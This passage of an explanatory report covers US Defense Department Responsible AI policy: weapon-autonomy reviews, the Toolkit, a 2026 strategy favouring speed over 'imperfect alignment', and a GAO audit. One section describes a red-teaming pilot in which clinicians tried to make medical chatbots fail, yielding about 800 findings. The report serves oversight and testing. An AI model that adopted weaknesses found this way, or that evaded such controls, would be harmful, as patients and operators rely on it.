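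In February 2024, two months before Johnson's interview, CDAO head Craig Martell said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, according to The Washington Times (2024). He added that there would always be "a responsible party who understands the boundaries of the technology" and takes responsibility for deploying it. This is compatible with the directive, which does not require a human in the loop. Martell's safeguard was a trained person who answers for the system, while Johnson emphasized the evidence a team assembles beforehand. A commander needs that evidence to know a weapon's limits, and someone must still act on it.

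### Reviews that outsiders cannot check

In March 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. After the update, officials stopped giving such answers. On 30 January 2023, they told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they could not comment on specific weapons. That August, a senior official said at a conference that reviews under the new version had begun, but that the subject was classified. In September, a spokesperson again declined to discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

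Human Rights Watch had asked for transparent reviews and limited use of the waiver. The silence also fits poorly with the Department of Defense's January 2023 press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, in which the department said it was committed to being a "transparent global leader". That release was about setting policies, however, and the department does publish the directive itself. The matter became more pressing later in 2023, when Hicks launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of expendable drones within two years. Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

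The department answered that the directive is designed to make sure it develops and fields such weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully, and that the department is always evaluating which reviews its systems need. It gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason for refusing to comment. One obvious reason is that a review package could describe a weapon's weaknesses and ways to fool it. But that would hardly prevent the department from publishing how many reviews it has held, how many weapons it has turned down or how often it has granted a waiver. The 2019 answer gave a count of this kind, which was zero.

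A classified toolkit makes outside scrutiny even harder. Outsiders can at least judge the questions in the public Toolkit, but they would see neither the questions nor the answers in a classified version for weapons. They would have to trust the officials who sign the approvals, the department's own lawyers and testers, and any members of Congress who ask to see the results.

### The directive in late 2026

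The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

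It is uncertain whether the update will keep the sixth requirement. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and does not mention the AI Ethical Principles. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the old governability principle. Robustness goes further than the reliability principle because it includes performance outside the intended conditions. But traceability has no direct equivalent among the four qualities, so an update that followed them closely could require tougher tests but no longer require auditable methods and data.

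Trump's AI memorandum revokes Biden-era guardrails that the administration considers too restrictive, according to Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to undermine safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Five days after Trump signed it, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. The draft would also specify more of what "appropriate" judgment requires, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and each system would have to keep records of its target selection. The department would set up a repository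 of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of the data that Johnson's trial needed. The bill would give more work to the department's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Work with allies

At a conference for government contractors in 2024, Johnson described "significant momentum and appetite" internationally for turning high-level principles into benchmarks, test procedures and metrics, so that countries could demonstrate that they were following their principles, GovConWire reported. He cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of norms that came out of a summit in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea was due to host the next summit in September 2024.

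Another of his examples was the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum created by the JAIC in 2020 in which 16 defence institutions exchange practices on data and AI. According to the CDAO, forces from 16 nations discussed their policies and the obstacles to adopting AI at the fifth meeting, in March 2022. Norway's defence ministry co-hosted the seventh, an online meeting on data quality in June 2023. The tenth, on 28 October 2024 in Reston, Virginia, was the first in person and covered how to implement Responsible AI. The eleventh, in June 2025, was about how to find uses for AI and get results from them.

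The Reston meeting was part of the CDAO's three-day Responsible AI in Defense Forum, where Johnson demonstrated the team's toolkits the next day. It is unclear whether he attended the Partnership's meeting or had any role in the Partnership. In an interview at the forum, John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, said that the Responsible AI team's work was starting to catch on with international partners, though he did not name them (DefenseScoop, *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules*, 2024). By July 2025, Johnson also had a formal channel to allies through his seat on NATO's Data and AI Review Board. It is unclear how far NATO or South Korea has adopted the Toolkit's methods.

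Shared assessments are most clearly useful when two countries' systems depend on each other. For example, if a Norwegian drone spots vehicles and sends their positions to an American unit, which decides whether to fire, the American commander needs to know how often the drone is wrong, and in what conditions. A report that it finds 90 per cent of vehicles is of little use until the Americans know whether the test included snow, decoys or vehicles half hidden under trees. If both countries used the same definitions and test conditions, the Americans could rely on the Norwegian result without repeating the whole test. If both also rated risks on the same scale, the Americans could carry the drone's risks over into their own assessment, as teams do with DAGR.

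Allies could still judge the same result by different pass marks, or have different legal obligations. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a shared view of risk would matter most for autonomous weapons, and Johnson expected the version of the Toolkit for those weapons to be classified.

### Work with other federal agencies

Johnson's team was also taking its methods to civilian agencies. The week before the forum, President Biden had issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which set out how the government should use AI for national security while protecting civil rights, privacy and safety. Johnson told the forum that his team was working on processes and digital tools that agencies could use to show they met the new requirements. Turner said this work belonged to one of four working groups under the federal Chief AI Officers Council. The group was defining minimum risk practices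 for the whole federal government, and Johnson had been invited to help lead it.

Turner thought the team's particular contribution was to combine existing resources. Developers could find plenty of tools for detecting bias or checking a dataset, he said, but they needed an intuitive way to turn the results into a "body of evidence" for the officials who approve their systems. Johnson had described much the same thing for weapon reviews. Turner also expected that the approval process under Directive 3000.09 could incorporate the new minimum practices. Less than two years later, Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and its accompanying guidance, so any tools the team had built around those rules would have needed revision.

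## Generative AI, reorganisation and the 2026 audit

In 2024, Johnson's division took on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. A chatbot is harder to assess than a vehicle detector because users can ask it anything, and its mistakes may be fluent sentences that only a specialist would recognise as false.

The department had already issued a memorandum of "guidelines and guardrails" on the risks of generative AI. On 11 December 2024 the CDAO published a generative AI version of the Toolkit to put that memorandum into practice. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the GenAI Toolkit keeps the original's structure and much of its content, with new or modified questions and 33 more tools. It also has a prescreening guide that helps teams decide whether they need generative AI. For example, a mechanic looking for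 a part number would do better with an ordinary database search, because generative AI might make up a number.

### The medical chatbot test

On 2 January 2025 the CDAO announced the results of a test of chatbots for military medicine. Johnson led the project for the CDAO, and Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran it with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health record systems. The test used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. An earlier exercise in the programme had offered a financial bounty in spring 2024.

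More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, took part in the pilot. They tried three well-known large language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. In DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025), a spokesperson said that the participants were volunteers who worked with fictional cases, and that the CDAO masked the models' identities to prevent bias. The participants produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. Some of the biases related to patients' demographics, but the spokesperson gave few details.

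Johnson called the programme "an essential pathfinder for generating a mass of testing data" in the CDAO's announcement, which the contracting news site OrangeSlices AI republished as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. He said it would also identify issues to consider and check possible fixes for later systems, since the department was still at an early stage with such uses.

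The figure of 800 is hard to interpret. It comes to about four findings per participant, but they could have come from a thousand conversations or twenty thousand. The announcement leaves out how many were duplicates, how many could have harmed a patient and which model did best. Even a failure rate would not apply directly to a clinic, because the participants were trying to cause failures. Still, the test shows that clinicians could find plenty to investigate before anyone used these models on patients.

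The findings could be more useful as material for later tests. The CDAO planned to turn them into benchmark datasets, fixed sets of test cases for comparing future products. Suppose a model's summary leaves out a fictional patient's penicillin allergy. Testers could keep the patient's record, require any summary of it to mention the allergy, and test every new model on that record. To look for demographic bias, they could change only the patient's sex or age and check whether the model's advice changes without a medical reason. The CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other components could run such exercises themselves.

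### Johnson's September 2025 keynote

By September 2025, Johnson was defining Responsible AI by three results: systems do what they are supposed to do, they don't do what they are not supposed to do, and warfighters trust them. The first two are the usual definition of AI assurance, to which his definition adds trust.

Johnson's definition is easier to remember than the five AI Ethical Principles, but it covers less. It does not require auditable methods or a person who is accountable for the outcome. A chatbot that gives worse advice to women fails the second condition only if someone has already listed this as something it must not do. The third condition also drops "justified" from the department's earlier phrase "justified confidence", so the definition works only if a system has to meet all three conditions together.

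Johnson said assurance is difficult because AI is advancing quickly, the assurance workforce has gaps, and methods for aligning AI and testing its alignment are immature. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers and users intend. His three approaches were crowdsourcing, automating and drawing on several disciplines.

Johnson's slides do not pair the approaches with the conditions, but each approach can help with at least one. Automated tests can help with the pace of change, because a team can rerun the same benchmark whenever a vendor updates a model, but they catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. Crowdsourcing brings in people whom the assurance office does not employ, as the medical test did. Specialists, who are in short supply, still have to sort the 800 findings, judge their severity and write the benchmark. Clinicians, psychologists and engineers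 working together may notice failures that one profession would miss. This could improve the testing of alignment, though it does not provide an agreed way to measure it.

The slides give the division's slogan as "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First" and list finding and reducing policy barriers as part of its work. They also quote Hicks, who had left office that January, on winning because of American values. Johnson was still making the same case for Responsible AI as the department had under Hicks, but with more emphasis on speed.

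### The CDAO's new place in the department

A month before the keynote, the department had moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary since its creation, so the change put another level between Johnson's division and the department's top leaders.

The reorganisation also affected the review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The under secretary for research and engineering is one of the officials who approve a weapon before development, and the CDAO, previously a separate office in this process, now reported to that under secretary. This may make cooperation quicker, but it makes it harder for the CDAO to object if the under secretary wants a weapon to proceed.

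Responsible AI was no longer handled by one division alone. CDAO officials told GAO that the office's policy branch was using "sandboxes", in which it worked with other agencies to compare AI uses with existing policy and find gaps and safety issues. Another branch planned to collect lessons from the department's use of Responsible AI tools. Officials described the Responsible AI Division's task as speeding adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while streamlining policy and regulatory barriers.

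### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). It calls for an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". These range from office chatbots to AI agents for battle management, which covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

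In a passage of the strategy headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and writes that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". AI companies often set such constraints in their terms of use, for example by forbidding customers to use a model in weapons. Hegseth gave the acquisition under secretary 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

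The Pathway addressed whether a system is trustworthy enough for its use and who is responsible for it, while the passage in the new strategy addresses what a vendor may forbid its military customer to do. There is a reasonable case for the change, because elected governments and courts are better placed than a company to decide what a military may do, and a commander should not lose a tool in a crisis over a contract term. But a use can be lawful even if the tool is not good enough for it. A vendor may prohibit targeting in its contract because it knows that its model misidentifies objects, and removing that clause will not make the model more accurate.

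The two meanings are compatible in principle, since the department could buy a model without usage limits and still put it through every stage of the Toolkit. Hegseth neither revoked nor mentioned the AI Ethical Principles, but he ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. That order covers guidance that Johnson's division had written.

Hegseth's instructions on speed probably matter more for Johnson's work than the passage on Responsible AI. The CDAO must have vendors deliver the latest models within 30 days of public release and treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". Objectivity is the other primary criterion, and reliability is not listed as one. Michael was to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. It is unclear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09, which is department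 policy. The Senate's draft bill would put weapon reviews into law, so the board could not waive them.

Defense One (2026) listed "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy tells the department to remove. The strategy's own list includes neither, but it does include test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate. The wording does not make clear whether Hegseth wanted to remove obstacles to testing or testing that is itself an obstacle. Removing testing would reduce the evidence on which assurance depends.

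The strategy also gives the CDAO new metrics for speed of deployment, use and mission impact, which will largely determine which systems keep their funding. Mission impact is close to what Johnson had hoped to study in 2024. A count of users is less informative, because a popular chatbot would score well even if it often misled people, and the strategy does not require a count of failures.

### The argument over speed

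"Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also argued that the department had historically used too little AI, as Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. According to the strategy, commercial models improve so fast that soldiers with one from last year are at a disadvantage. Under the strategy, teams are expected to give operators new tools, collect their feedback within days and update the tools faster than an enemy can adapt. In September 2026, amid growing calls to slow AI development, the department's top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

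Field experiments can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss, and waiting for a perfect test has drawbacks. This argument is strongest for tools whose errors do little harm and are easy to notice. If a chatbot writes a poor draft of a memo, the user can fix it. Learning from failure works less well for an agent that recommends targets, because its first serious error may kill someone, and the operators may never find out that it was an error.

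Hegseth applied the argument to more than minor errors. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Four months earlier, Johnson had named immature alignment testing as one of the main difficulties in his field. If Johnson was right, nobody can say how large the risk from imperfect alignment is for a given system, so nobody can yet know that the risk of moving too slowly is larger. The balance will also differ between a scheduling tool and a drone swarm.

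Owen Daniels of CSET rejected the idea that the department has to choose, saying that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI" (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). He said good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends safety thresholds during procurement, red teaming before deployment and benchmarks throughout a model's life. These measures would fit the 30-day target only if most of the tests ran automatically, as Johnson also wanted.

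The use of GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, is some evidence against the trust argument behind the Pathway. The platform opened in December 2025 to a workforce of about three million, and by September 2026 it had drawn more than two million users in a single week. Distrust evidently did not greatly hinder adoption of office chatbots, even though most posts in the Responsible AI Division were vacant by then. The figure does not show whether people use the chatbots well or rely on answers they should check, or whether soldiers would accept AI as readily in combat.

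### How GAO carried out its audit

GAO published its audit of Responsible AI on 14 October 2026, after two years of work. A Senate committee had asked for it in a report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025. The auditors examined the department's guidance, interviewed officials and surveyed ten components: the five military services under the department, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

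The ten cases, one from each component, included automatic target recognition. They cannot represent the whole department, which reported 378 AI uses and probably had more, officials told GAO. According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so the answers cannot reflect the strategy's effects.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
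|---|---|
| At least one step towards the governance tenet | 10 had taken one |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 reported none |

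Components had made more progress in setting up oversight bodies than in identifying risks. Nine had set up a body or started to, but four had not identified operational risks, so at least three had done the first without the second. Some of their systems may have been at an early stage, but an oversight body can do little until the risks have been identified.

The Air Force reported that its commercial partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny. The Toolkit cannot solve this problem, and a team can hardly meet the traceability principle if the vendor won't disclose how it built the model. "Any lawful use" clauses would not help, since they govern only how the department may use a model.

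### The council that stopped meeting

The Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four components told GAO they had run into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from other components while it built its governance structure.

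CDAO officials said other priorities had kept the Responsible AI Division from organising meetings, citing the guidance on generative AI and the division's contribution to federal resources for managing AI risk. Both were real demands on a small team. Later updates to the GenAI Toolkit and the federal work might explain why there were still no meetings the following summer, but work on the toolkit's first version cannot, because it came out on 11 December 2024, near the start of the gap.

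This is the GAO finding most relevant to Johnson's programme. His division was responsible for organising the meetings, and it produced new guidance while the components had no regular forum to discuss using the existing guidance. It is not publicly known whether he personally made that choice. The weakness predated his time as chief, since the council had existed since May 2021 without a charter setting how often it met. It still had no charter when GAO reported, and the auditors warned that it could lapse again.

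### Unfilled posts and unfinished tasks

A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled by February 2026, or one staff member for every 126 known AI uses. GAO found that the shortage had kept the CDAO from taking further steps on Responsible AI. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructured after moving under Michael.

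Johnson could not settle that question alone. The restructuring came from above him, and he had listed workforce gaps among his main difficulties in September 2025. Hegseth's strategy ordered the use of special hiring and pay authorities to bring technical staff into AI roles, so the department had ways to hire quickly. The vacancies therefore suggest that Responsible AI was a low priority for the department's leaders in early 2026. They are weaker evidence about earlier years, for which there are no public staffing figures.

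The shortage was part of a wider problem. In an earlier audit, GAO had recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information.

CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, nearly four years after Hicks signed it. The components were responsible for most of the tasks, so this total is weaker evidence about Johnson's division than the council's lapse is.

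### Recommendations and another new name

In November 2024, before GAO examined the CDAO's management, the DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* assessed how the office governs and buys AI. It made two recommendations to the CDAO. The inspectors had already confirmed that the office had carried out one, and management had agreed to the other or proposed a suitable response.

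GAO also recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the Working Council, with roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. The department agreed to both by email. Neither has a public deadline, and GAO listed both as open in October 2026. A charter is easy to write, but meeting the division's workforce needs will probably be harder if the posts stay empty, as officials expected, unless the department reassigns people from elsewhere. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, which were still open in May 2026.

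Within six weeks of the audit, the department had changed its frontier AI organisation again, rebranding it as the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders and redesigning its website, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Experts urged the Pentagon to release more information about the new office, as the CDAO used to do. It is unclear where the Responsible AI Division now belongs, or who will write the council's charter.
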